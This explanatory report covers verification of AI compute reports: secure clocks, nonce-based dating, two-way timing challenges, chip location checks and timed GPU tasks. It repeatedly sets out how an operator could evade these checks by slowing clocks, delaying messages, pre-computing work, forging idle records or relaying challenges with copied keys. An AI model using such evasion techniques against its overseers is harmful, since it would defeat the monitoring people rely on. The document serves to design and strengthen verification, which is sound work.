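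The signed reading includes some protection against resets. According to wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, it contains the clock value, a count of resets, a count of restarts, and a flag called "safe". In the TPM code that Android publishes, the flag changes to "no" if the previous session ended without an orderly shutdown. An operator that cuts the power to turn the clock back would therefore leave evidence in the next reading.

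Slowing the clock is easier. Code in the QEMU repository lets software adjust the rate in steps of 1%, 0.1% or less, which honest operators need to correct a clock that runs fast or slow. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that an attacker who owns a TPM can configure it to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. A 5% cut is well within that range, and the TPM would put a genuine signature on every slow reading.

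T3E, a design by Hamidy and colleagues, uses the TPM to keep time for an enclave. The enclave first gets the correct time from an outside authority, then requests signed ticks from the TPM to move its own clock forward. On three test machines, a tick took between 30 and about 400 milliseconds on average, depending on the TPM and the type of signature.

Because the operating system carries the ticks, it could delay them. T3E therefore lets the program use each tick only a limited number of times:

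maximum uses = average time between ticks ÷ average time between uses

If ticks arrive every 138 milliseconds and the program needs the time every 2 milliseconds, the limit is 69 uses per tick. When a tick is late, the program runs out of uses and has to wait, so its users notice the slowdown. The right limit is hard to set for a program whose workload varies. Fernandez and colleagues add that if the user never gives up waiting, the error can become arbitrarily large.

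A more basic problem for compute reports is that the operator causing the slowdown may be the only party able to notice it. T3E also assumes an honestly configured TPM. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on digital clocks, finds that neither TimeSeal nor T3E includes a secure way to stay synchronised with outside time.

### Machines that correct one another

Triad, the design by Fernandez and colleagues, uses three enclaves on different machines. Each one copies the timestamp counter into protected memory many times per millisecond. After an interruption, an enclave marks its own time as unreliable and requests the current time from another enclave. If the other enclave's time is higher, the interrupted enclave adopts it. If it is lower, the interrupted enclave adds the smallest possible step to its own last value, so that its clock never goes backwards. The enclaves contact an outside time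 server only when all three are interrupted at once.

In a sample run without attacks, the three clocks had average errors of 0.42, 0.08 and 0.18 milliseconds, with a worst case of 28 milliseconds. To detect a slowed counter, Triad compares it with the number of simple instructions the processor completes, and shuts the enclave down if the two differ by more than 5%. A 4% slowdown would pass this check and last until the enclave next took its time from another source. The check could be much stricter. When Bettinger and colleagues repeated the count on a processor with a fixed speed, they got about 632,182 instructions per measurement with a standard deviation of 2.9, after removing two outliers.

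They then got around the check without tampering with the counter. Triad measures how fast its counter ticks by asking the time server to wait for a set period before replying. The attacker can't read the encrypted request but can tell from the timing how long the server waited. In the experiment, the attacker delayed the replies to one-second requests by 100 milliseconds and let immediate replies through. The enclave counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks but treated them as one second's worth, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second from then on.

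At that rate a 30-day run would appear to last about 27.3 days. The attacker must also keep interruptions rare, since each one makes the enclave consult the others, but whoever controls the operating system can do that. Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock run fast, and the honest machines followed it because Triad always adopts the higher time. Even without an attack, the clocks in these tests drifted by around 110 parts per million, which would be about five minutes over 30 days.

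*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor design. Each enclave measures its tick rate over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so that a short delay affects the measurement less. Other enclaves can confirm its time but can't change it, and each side must find the other's clock consistent with its own. An enclave also marks its own time as suspect if 1.5 seconds pass without an interruption, so an operator can't isolate it by leaving it undisturbed.

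TriHaRd's clocks stayed within one millisecond of the reference when nobody attacked them. When one of three machines was hostile, its clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, but it could supply timestamps only 60% of the time. The attack test ran all three enclaves on a single server, so it doesn't show how the design would perform under attack across a data centre.

TriHaRd assumes that a majority of the machines have honest operating systems. This is reasonable for a marketplace where many independent owners rent out servers. But an operator reporting its own compute may own every machine in the group and can slow them all together. The verifier could add enough machines of its own to form a majority, but it would then be relying on its own clocks anyway.

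### Protected counters in virtual machines

TDX and SEV-SNP, Intel's and AMD's TEEs for virtual machines, offer a timestamp counter that the hypervisor can't adjust while the virtual machine is running. TDX detects a change to the counter's offset and reports an error when the virtual machine resumes. AMD's version, SecureTSC, stores the counter's multiplier and offset in an encrypted page of the virtual machine's memory.

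*Not So Secure TSC* (Juffinger, Neela and Gruss) tested SecureTSC on a server processor and confirmed that writing to the ordinary counter had no effect on it. Readings from different cores differed by at most about 0.13 seconds. The hypervisor still chooses the counter's frequency when it starts the virtual machine, but this does no harm as long as the software inside checks the frequency, which it can read from the hardware. The weakness the paper demonstrates concerns privacy. The counter reveals how long the physical machine has been on, which lets an attacker work out which virtual machines share a server. AMD replied that this was outside its threat model for the feature.

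Of these designs, the protected counters seem the most useful for a report, because they work without help from other machines. They measure the time since the machine started, so the verifier has to supply the date. They also belong to the CPU, so they don't record what the AI chips do. If the operator pauses a virtual machine for 36 hours and lets another one use the chips, then when the first one resumes, the counter will show only that 36 hours have passed.

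The verifier also learns the reading only through a signed report, which the operator could forge using an attack like TEE.fail. An owner with physical access might replace the oscillator that drives the counter. The experiments on these clocks tested attacks through software and networks, not tampering with the hardware. Altering thousands of circuit boards would be slow, though, while a software setting can be changed on every server in a cluster at once.

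### Dating a record by the verifier's clock

These designs aim for millisecond accuracy, but a verifier looking for 18 missing hours could accept an error of an hour if that let it trust fewer things. It can do this with a nonce, a commitment and its own clock.

Suppose the verifier releases a nonce at time *a*. The operator writes the nonce into a record, hashes the record and sends the hash, which the verifier receives at time *b*. The finished record contains the nonce, so it can't have existed before *a*, and the hash fixes its contents, so it must have existed by *b*. Therefore:

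*a* ≤ time at which the operator made the record ≤ *b*

Both times come from the verifier's clock, so the chip doesn't need one. Delay is a serious problem for the designs above but fairly harmless here, because if the nonce reaches the operator late or the hash takes ten minutes to arrive, the interval is wider than necessary but still contains the true time. The method requires a nonce that stayed secret until *a*, a sound hash function, and a verifier whose clock is right.

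Triad contains a similar argument. If an event happens while an enclave is interrupted, Fernandez and colleagues place it between the last timestamp the enclave saved and the next one it received. The nonce and the commitment replace those two timestamps with ones the operator had no part in producing.

With hourly nonces, the verifier could publish a nonce at 14:00, and the operator's software would include it in every record until 15:00. The software would then hash the hour's records together and send the verifier the hash. If the hash arrives at 15:02, any record in the batch that contains the nonce was made between 14:00 and 15:02. Over 30 days the verifier receives 720 hashes, however many chips the cluster has. The verifier can check nonces only in the records that the operator later reveals, and it should treat the date of any record with an outdated nonce as unreliable.

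The length of a run follows from its first and last records. If the operator made the first between *a*₁ and *b*₁ and the last between *a*₂ and *b*₂, then:

*a*₂ − *b*₁ ≤ time between the two records ≤ *b*₂ − *a*₁

For intervals of one hour, the two limits are two hours apart, which is precise enough to expose a cut of 18.

A clock that runs 5% slow loses an hour every 20 hours. After 20 hours, every timestamp is earlier than the release of the nonce in the same record, which is impossible for an accurate clock. By the end of the run, the difference is 36 hours. If the operator slows the clock by only 2.5%, the same contradiction appears after 40 hours. The operator can avoid it by correcting the timestamps, but then the log shows the true length of the run.

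The commitments also make rollback harder. An operator that restores its log to day 10 can't withdraw the hashes it has already sent for days 10 and 11, so the restored log won't match them. The operator could still send hashes of a false log from the start, for example by running a second copy of the logging software to produce the log it shows the verifier.

### The date of the record and the date of the work

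The operator could still have done the work before *a*. It can finish a calculation on Monday, save the result, and on Thursday put it into a record with that day's nonce. The record is then correctly dated to Thursday, but it shows only that the work was finished by *b*, because a result has to exist before anyone can hash it.

In the example, the operator could start training 36 hours before the declared start and withhold the results. Over the next 28.5 days, it would add them to its records a few at a time, always with the current nonce. The log would then contain 30 days of training in 28.5 days of valid records. The chips would appear to have run at 42.1% utilisation instead of 40%, and nobody would find that suspicious. To avoid detection, the operator would also have to understate the token count.

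The nonce can show when the work was done only if it changes the calculation itself. For instance, the operator could use each hour's nonce to set the order of the model's next batch of training data. The order affects the model's weights, so weights that the operator calculated earlier with another order would be wrong. The verifier would have to repeat part of the training to check this. Timed tasks built on delay functions, which take a known minimum time to compute, are another way to make work depend on a nonce.

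*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a related measure in which the evidence for each piece of work would include intermediate values from inside the model. The system would transform these values in real time using a nonce from the verifier. They would be weaker proof of when the work was done if the operator could store the original values and transform them later. But intermediate values take up far more space than the model's final outputs, so storing 36 hours of them for a whole cluster might be impractical.

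Even a calculation that depends on the nonce shows only that some hardware ran it after *a*. The operator may have used undeclared chips.

### Hours without a record

An operator can also record nothing for 36 hours and claim a later start. Its records will all be correctly dated, and the first will support that claim. To find the gap, the verifier has to require a record from every declared chip in every hour, including idle hours.

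For the example cluster, that makes 7.2 million records. If the operator stops recording on all chips for 36 hours, 360,000 records will be missing. About 180,000 missing chip-hours would hide the part of the run above the threshold, and the operator could spread them over the month and blame repairs. If the cluster's chips are normally out of service 3% of the time, genuine outages would account for 216,000 missing chip-hours, which is more than the operator needs.

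In Cankaya's system, the verifier would notice if the expected hashes stopped arriving. But he warns that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software caused it. The check won't deter cheating if operators can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. He wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

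A careful operator would leave no gap and fill the 36 hours with records that list the chips as idle. These records would contain the right nonces and arrive on time. To check whether they were true, the verifier would need evidence of what the chips were doing in those hours.

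## Symmetric challenges: timing an exchange from both ends

An hourly nonce dates a record to within about an hour. The verifier can compare the operator's clock with its own to within milliseconds by timing a single question and its answer. The same timing lets it put an upper limit on how far away the answering chip is and how long the chip took to reply.

A *challenge* is a question, containing a nonce, that the prover must answer correctly, usually before a deadline. In a *symmetric challenge protocol*, each side challenges the other and times the reply. Three messages are enough. The verifier sends a challenge, the prover returns its answer with a challenge of its own, and the verifier answers that challenge.

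"Symmetric challenge" has no standard definition, and cryptographers usually use "symmetric" to describe a key, not an exchange. In NIST's glossary entry *Challenge-Response Protocol*, the party being tested combines the challenge with a secret, which is a symmetric key if both sides hold it. The ISO/IEC (2008) standard on "symmetric encipherment algorithms" uses the word in this sense, and some of its mechanisms authenticate only one of the two parties. A protocol can therefore use a symmetric key even if every challenge comes from the same side.

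*Symmetric* can also describe the exchange itself. *On the Use of Key Assignment Schemes in Authentication Protocols* (2013) describes two parties authenticating each other by "symmetrically running two instances" of a one-way protocol, though neither times the other's replies. Engineers who measure distances by radio call an exchange symmetric if both sides wait equally long before replying. Checking clocks depends on both sides issuing challenges and timing the answers, whichever keys they use.

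### Comparing clocks with four timestamps

Suppose the verifier sends a challenge at *t*₁ and receives the reply at *t*₄, both on its own clock. The prover receives the challenge at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both on the prover's clock, and discloses these two readings. If the *offset* is how far the prover's clock is ahead, the two messages give two equations:

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = outward delay + offset

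*t*₃ − *t*₄ = offset − return delay

Adding them and halving the result gives:

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2 = offset + (outward delay − return delay) / 2

The verifier uses the left side as its estimate of the offset. The estimate is exact if both messages took equally long, and otherwise it is wrong by half the difference between the two delays. Since neither delay can be negative, the error is at most half of their sum. The verifier can calculate this sum, the network round trip, from the same four timestamps:

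network round trip = (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂)

*Encryption is Futile* (Annessi, Fabini and colleagues, 2018) gives an example for the Precision Time Protocol, a widely used method of synchronising clocks over a network. One clock is 10 units ahead of the other. When each message takes 2 units, the offset is correctly estimated as 10. The estimate falls to 7 if only the return message takes 8 units, and rises to 13 if only the outward message does. The round trip takes 10 units in both cases, so the error of 3 is within the limit of 5, which is half the round trip.

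If the network round trip takes 20 milliseconds, each comparison is accurate to within 10 milliseconds. Two comparisons an hour apart therefore fix the rate of the prover's clock to within:

20 ms / 3,600 s ≈ 5.6 parts per million

This is accurate enough to detect ordinary differences between clocks. *Clock Error Analysis of Common Time of Flight based Positioning Methods* (von Tschirschnitz, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) gives 20 parts per million in either direction as typical for a quartz oscillator. A clock set to run 5% slow is off by 50,000 parts per million and loses 20 milliseconds every 0.4 seconds, so comparing the clocks again a few seconds later would expose it.

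A clock could still run slow for half an hour and then fast for the next, so the verifier should make its comparisons at times the operator can't predict. The first and last comparisons limit the error in the run's total elapsed time to 20 milliseconds, whatever the clock did in between.

The operator controls its end of the network and can deliberately make the delays unequal. Annessi and colleagues recognised the protocol's messages in encrypted traffic from their length, timing and direction alone, and delayed the ones they chose. Averaging over many exchanges barely helps, because the average includes the added delay. They conclude that nobody can guarantee synchronisation to within 10 microseconds over an untrusted network.

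A verifier of compute reports needs far less precision than that. To take 18 hours off a 30-day run through delays alone, the operator would have to hold back a message for at least 18 hours. The verifier can reject any exchange that takes longer than a second and rely most on those with the shortest round trips, since the round-trip time limits the possible error.

### Cancelling drift when measuring distance

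The same timestamps give an estimate of how long a message takes to travel, and therefore of distance, which engineers call *ranging*. Let *R*ᵥ be the full round trip on the verifier's clock and *D*ₚ the prover's wait before replying, on the prover's clock. If the message takes equally long in both directions:

travel time = (*R*ᵥ − *D*ₚ) / 2

Two different clocks measured these two quantities. Suppose the verifier's clock is wrong by a small fraction *e*ᵥ and the prover's by *e*ₚ. The error in the travel time is then (*e*ᵥ*R*ᵥ − *e*ₚ*D*ₚ) / 2. Because the round trip consists of the wait and two journeys, this is equal to:

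error = ½ × *D*ₚ × (*e*ᵥ − *e*ₚ) + *e*ᵥ × travel time

At short range, the second term is tiny, but the first grows with the wait. With a wait of 1 millisecond and clock rates that differ by 20 parts per million, the first term is 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 3 metres. Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues assume two clocks that are wrong by 20 parts per million in opposite directions and get 6 metres. *Time Difference of Arrival Extraction from Two-Way Ranging* (2022) derives the same error formula.

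A challenge in the other direction removes most of this error. After receiving the reply, the verifier waits for a period *D*ᵥ and sends a third message. The prover times its own round trip, *R*ₚ, from sending its reply to receiving the third message. The estimate now uses all four quantities:

travel time = (*R*ᵥ − *D*ₚ + *R*ₚ − *D*ᵥ) / 4

Suppose the prover's clock runs fast. The prover then overstates its own wait, which makes the travel time in the first half of the exchange look too short. It also overstates the round trip that it times in the second half, which makes the travel time look too long. If both sides wait equally long, the errors caused by the waits cancel. If they don't, von Tschirschnitz and colleagues show that a quarter of the difference remains:

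error ≈ ¼ × (*D*ₚ − *D*ᵥ) × (*e*ᵥ − *e*ₚ)

With waits of 1 and 1.1 milliseconds and the same clocks as before, the error is 0.5 nanoseconds, or 15 centimetres instead of 3 metres.

Two devices can rarely schedule their replies so precisely that the waits are identical. In 2016, Neirynck, Luk and McLaughlin published a way of processing the same three messages that doesn't need equal waits. One version of their formula is:

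travel time = (*R*ᵥ × *R*ₚ − *D*ᵥ × *D*ₚ) / (2 × (*R*ₚ + *D*ₚ))

The error in the prover's clock multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so it cancels however long the waits were. The remaining error is the travel time multiplied by *e*ᵥ, the error in the verifier's clock. Neirynck and colleagues point out that this is an advantage if one device has a better clock than the other, and a verifier can afford a good one. If the verifier's clock is wrong by 20 parts per million, the error in the measured distance to a chip 1,000 kilometres away would be 20 metres.

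Over the internet, indirect routes and congestion cause errors of many kilometres, so a few metres of error from clock drift make no practical difference. Drift matters when the reply is slow. If a prover takes an hour to answer a computationally heavy challenge, a difference of 20 parts per million between the clock rates throws off the one-sided estimate of travel time by 36 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel 10,800 kilometres.

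### What a dishonest prover can change

All of these formulas rely on both sides reporting their readings truthfully and on each clock keeping a steady rate during the exchange. In the one-sided version, a prover that overstates its wait by 1 millisecond reduces the calculated travel time by half a millisecond and appears 150 kilometres closer than it is.

The third message doesn't prevent this. A prover that adds 1 millisecond to its reported wait can take 1 millisecond off its reported round trip, which leaves *R*ₚ + *D*ₚ unchanged. The verifier therefore can't detect the change by comparing that sum with *R*ᵥ + *D*ᵥ, which should equal it apart from drift because both cover the same length of time. The prover still appears 150 kilometres closer, and Neirynck and colleagues' formula gives the same wrong answer.

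| Quantity | Who measures it | What a dishonest prover can do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's round trip | Verifier | Lengthen it by waiting, or shorten it with a faster route or processor, but never below the travel time of light |
| Prover's wait | Prover | State a false figure |
| Prover's round trip | Prover | State a false figure |
| Offset between the clocks | Both | Choose it, by choosing which timestamps to disclose |

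The operator could also use one clock to answer challenges and another to timestamp its logs. If the first were accurate and the second ran 5% slow, the comparisons would all look excellent even though the training records were misdated. The verifier would have to find the discrepancy in the records themselves, for example from the nonces in them.

Two-way comparison works better when the operator can slow the clock but can't forge its readings. This is true of the trusted platform module, whose owner can change its rate but doesn't hold the key that signs its readings. Even if the module takes 400 milliseconds to sign, the verifier would detect a clock running 5% slow in about ten seconds. The operator could still leave the module alone and use a different clock for the log, so the verifier would have to require that the log contain the module's signed readings.

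*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) examines which timing protocols can withstand an attacker who sits between an accurate clock and a second clock that synchronises to it. One-way signals, such as those from navigation satellites, always fail because the attacker can record the signal and replay it late, and the receiver can't tell the delay from an error in its own clock. Signing the signal doesn't help because the late copy has the same signature. A remote verifier therefore couldn't rely on the date from a satellite receiver on the operator's roof.

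For two-way protocols, Narula and Humphreys prove that three conditions are necessary:

- Both sides must send signals that the attacker can't predict. If the challenge were predictable, the attacker could deliver a copy early. If the reply were predictable, the attacker could send it and hold back the challenge for as long as it liked.
- There must be no route that is faster by more than the error the system tolerates. Otherwise the attacker could send the challenge along the faster route and delay the reply by the time it gained. The round trip would look normal, but the second clock would be wrong.
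- The side that starts the exchange must know how long the round trip should take, including the other side's wait, and must be able to measure it. Otherwise it can't distinguish an attack from normal variation.

They also prove that stricter versions of the conditions are sufficient. The Precision Time Protocol fails because it assumes that delays are equal in both directions, and an attacker can make them unequal.

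Their proof relies on the second clock's owner waiting for the agreed time before it replies. In a compute report, the second clock's owner is the prover, so the verifier can't rely on that. It does still have an unpredictable nonce, its own clock and the speed of light. The prover may delay its reply but can't send a correct one before the challenge arrives. Therefore:

2 × distance / speed of light + processing time ≤ *t*₄ − *t*₁

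The response time limits distance and processing time together. If a correct reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the device that answered was within 1,500 kilometres. If the verifier also knows the device is at least 600 kilometres away, the two journeys took at least 4 milliseconds, which leaves at most 6 to compute the answer. A prover can pretend to be further away or slower than it is, but not closer or faster. Repeating the test can only tighten the limit, since every correct reply gives a valid one and the verifier can keep the lowest.

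Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned this argument into a method called *distance bounding* in 1993. The simplest versions use single-bit challenges so that processing takes almost no time. *GDB* (2010), which extends the method to groups of devices, describes how each side first commits to a string of random bits. The verifier sends one of its bits, and the prover immediately replies with 0 if that bit matches its own next bit and 1 if it doesn't. After many such rounds, the prover reveals its bits. The verifier then checks that every answer is correct and arrived within the maximum time, as *Privacy in RFID and mobile objects* (2013) describes for a similar protocol.

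To seem closer than it is, a prover has to reply before it receives the bit, so it has to guess and will be wrong half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

Distance bounding can also run in both directions. *GDB* describes a version in which each reply is also a challenge to the other side, which takes fewer messages than two separate runs. This is the closest published protocol to a symmetric challenge that works when the parties distrust each other. Two states could use it to check each other's equipment at the same time. Each would use its own clock to limit the possible distance to the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's timestamps.

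### Locating chips by network delay

The most developed use of timed challenges on AI chips is to check where the chips are. Governments want to know this mainly to enforce export controls. The same check would help show that the chips declared in a compute report are at the declared site.

In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip opens an encrypted connection to a *landmark server*, whose location is known, and the server sends it a challenge. The chip signs its reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay and converts it into a distance. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. Satellite navigation would be simpler, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often can't get through data centre walls and that attackers can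 fake them.

Converting a delay into a distance is the difficult part. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum, and internet cables seldom follow a straight line. A verifier that allows for this can draw smaller circles, but some may be too small to contain the chip. If the verifier assumes straight fibre, a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of about 1,000 kilometres. A chip 1,400 kilometres away could still reply in time if its owner had a radio link that carried signals through air at close to the speed of light, because the round trip would take only 9.3 milliseconds.

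O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of attack, in which a chip's owner uses satellite connections or private cables to get faster replies. They suggest taking many measurements from many landmarks, so that the owner would have to fake all of them consistently. A verifier could also assume that every signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, and accept circles that are 50% wider. O'Gara and colleagues worry less about slow replies, because the regulator can assume that a chip is in a forbidden place if the measurements can't rule it out. A congested network would then count against an honest owner, and they list reducing such false alarms as an open research question.

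Ordinary services that locate internet addresses by delay were not designed for targets that fake their location. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) presents a network of distributed verifiers as the first real-time method to account for common location-faking tactics. The network was designed to check the locations of web servers, but a chip's owner has the same opportunities to tamper with delays as a server's operator.

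*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports measurements on two rented Nvidia GPUs. With 167 public landmarks, the method placed a V100, an older data-centre chip, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations in the test. It placed a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, to within 44 kilometres. Accuracy depended mostly on how close the landmarks were. The results suggest that delay can usually identify a chip's region, though two chips are a very small sample.

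Timing the exchange can't show which building the chip is in. An operator with a declared data centre and an undeclared one 50 kilometres away could answer from either. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer who says that authenticated delays can tell a chip in North America from one in north-east Asia "to a limited degree".

A verifier could do better by putting its own server inside the declared data centre. A total delay of 100 microseconds would mean the chip was within 15 kilometres. Signing the reply also takes time, and each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that signing probably takes under a millisecond. The verifier can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because an operator that had copied the key could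 sign on a faster processor. Distance bounding avoids the problem by leaving the signature until after the timed rounds.

A short delay shows only that some device answered from nearby, so the verifier relies on the key to identify the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that if an owner can copy a chip's key into another device, that device can answer from the declared location while the chip works elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. Their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

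*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also uses this type of fingerprint. The method measures how quickly each of the GPU's processing blocks responds and ties the reply to that pattern, so that a relay near the landmark can't answer in the chip's place. It would also help with rented GPUs whose users can't access the built-in attestation keys. Neither work establishes how well a fingerprint would resist a state that had years to imitate it.

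Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne of less than $1 million over several years for a system with several dozen landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google cloud servers, so a verifier might not need to build its own.

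According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing location checks based on the delay between its chips and its servers. The Decoder reports these checks come with Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software and are about as accurate as other internet-based location services. At the end of November 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

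These would be poor landmarks for a rival state, because an American company runs both the servers and the software. A treaty partner would need servers of its own, and chips whose keys it had some reason to trust.

American law may soon require a location check, though not necessarily one based on delay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. It also cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that signals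 would be the cheapest option.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae also reports that Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

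## Timed computing tasks as a check on activity

When an operator's records list chips as idle, a verifier can test the claim by giving each chip a task that needs most of its capacity for a known time. A correct and prompt answer shows that the chip was free.

Distance bounding keeps the processing as short as possible, but here the verifier makes it long on purpose. Suppose the task takes at least *m* seconds when the whole chip works on it at the best possible speed, and the answer arrives after *r* seconds on the verifier's clock. Then:

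time left for other work ≤ *r* − *m*

If *m* is 10 seconds and *r* is 10.2 seconds, the chip could have spent at most 0.2 seconds, or 2% of the interval, on anything else.

A verifier that draws a conclusion from a fast answer assumes that it knows the best possible speed, that no other machine supplies the answer, and that the operator can't predict the challenge. To draw conclusions from a slow answer too, it must also assume that slowness has only one likely cause. All four assumptions predate AI chips, because researchers first used timed tasks to check the software on much smaller devices.

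### Checking software with a stopwatch

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) describes two early systems before presenting a version for GPUs. In one of them, SWATT, a device reads its own memory in a pseudo-random order and combines the contents into a checksum. The verifier checks the result and how long it took. If an attacker has altered part of the memory, the attacker's code has to check every read and substitute the original content where necessary, which slows the calculation. SWATT covers the entire memory, so it takes too long on machines with a lot of memory.

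Pioneer (2005) computes a checksum of only its own verification code, which then hashes the program that the verifier wants to check. Its designers tailored the checksum to one processor, Intel's Pentium 4, so that any tampering would noticeably slow the calculation.

Both systems test whether software is intact, not whether a processor is idle. But a checksum that uses the processor's full capacity tests both, because any other program running at the same time will slow the checksum down.

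This approach is called *software-based attestation*. Unlike the attestation that chip makers offer, it needs no secret key in the hardware, which the owner might extract. Its security depends entirely on the timing instead. The verifier must know the exact hardware, and it is difficult to prove that nobody could write a faster checksum. The device must also get no outside help during the test, which is hard to ensure if the verifier is at the other end of a network. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues criticised the existing software-based techniques for lacking concrete security guarantees.

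### SAGE on a data-centre GPU

SAGE avoids network delays during the timed task by running the verifier next to the GPU, as a program in an SGX enclave on the host's CPU. A message between the CPU and GPU takes about 500 nanoseconds. An outside party can check the enclave by ordinary attestation.

The GPU is an A100, the generation before the H100. The enclave sends a separate nonce to each of the GPU's 108 processing blocks, which calculate a checksum of the code they are running. Each step reads a pseudo-random part of that code from memory. The read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, during which a GPU would normally wait. SAGE fills the wait with shifts and additions that also affect the checksum, so an attacker has no unused cycles. It also occupies all the registers, the chip's fastest storage. An attacker who needs one more register has to use shared memory, which takes about 30 cycles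 to reach instead of 4.

Ivanov and colleagues ran the checksum loop 100,000 times per test and repeated the test 100 times. Each test took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds, and ran at 99% of the chip's peak instruction rate. They set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They estimate that an honest GPU would exceed this limit about 0.5% of the time, in which case the test starts again.

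A simulated attack added one do-nothing instruction to the program's 428 instructions. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum was 0.4966, just above the limit. This is impressively precise for a processor running thousands of threads at once.

The test with the extra instruction left out the self-rewriting code in SAGE's full design. This code changes itself at every step, which prevents an attacker from running an altered copy of the program while calculating the checksum from the original. An A100 loads a rewritten instruction only if its instruction cache, a small store of code waiting to run, overflows. The program therefore had to be much longer with this protection on, and the chip reached only 75% of its peak rate because it kept waiting for new instructions. An attacker might be able to use some of that waiting time.

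Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the CPU then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check an answer that the GPU had produced in 12.4 seconds. Even the simple version is slow to check, because the verifier has to calculate the whole checksum itself. On the faster of the two CPU systems, this took 21.6 seconds for each half-second test. Checking one test from each of the 10,000 chips in the example cluster, with different nonces, would take such a system 60 hours.

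SAGE also assumes a different attacker. The published version protects a machine's owner from remote attackers who can change software but not hardware. The 2022 preprint covers an attacker who has physical access to the server but doesn't attack the GPU chip itself. However, it assumes that the test runs on the fastest GPU available, and the operator of a large data centre may well have a faster GPU than the one being tested.

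### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy, which is the case that matters for compute reports. They test four kinds of task, each loading a different part of the chip. They describe the results as heuristic signs of use and don't claim that the tests would withstand every attack.

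In a **hash search**, the verifier sends a random string, and the GPU looks for a number that, when hashed with the string, gives a result below a target. The only known method is to keep guessing, but the verifier can check a solution with one hash. Cryptocurrencies use the same type of puzzle, called *proof of work*. Monfared and colleagues chose Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory (1 megabyte per thread in their tests), which makes it harder to compute cheaply on specialised chips.

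The time a single search takes depends heavily on luck. If the GPU makes *R* guesses a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average solving time is 1/(*Rp*), but about 5% of searches take more than three times as long. The verifier therefore needs many solutions. Monfared and colleagues suggest at least 20, with a statistical test that accounts for the randomness. With 20 solutions, a test that passes a chip working at exactly the required rate 95% of the time still passes a chip working at half that rate about 7% of the time. The verifier would need roughly 1,000 solutions to detect, with similar reliability, a chip that diverts 10% of its capacity.

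**Repeated squaring.** The GPU takes a number *g*, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *N*, and repeats this *T* times:

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. The chain is a *verifiable delay function*, a delay function whose result is quick to check. *N* is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows them can compute the result faster, so the operator must not choose *N*.

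The quick check uses a prime *q* that both sides derive from a hash of the puzzle and the result. Dividing 2^*T* by *q* gives a quotient *k* and a remainder *s*. The GPU sends π = *g*^*k* mod *N* along with *y*, and the verifier checks that:

π^*q* × *g*^*s* ≡ *y* (mod *N*)

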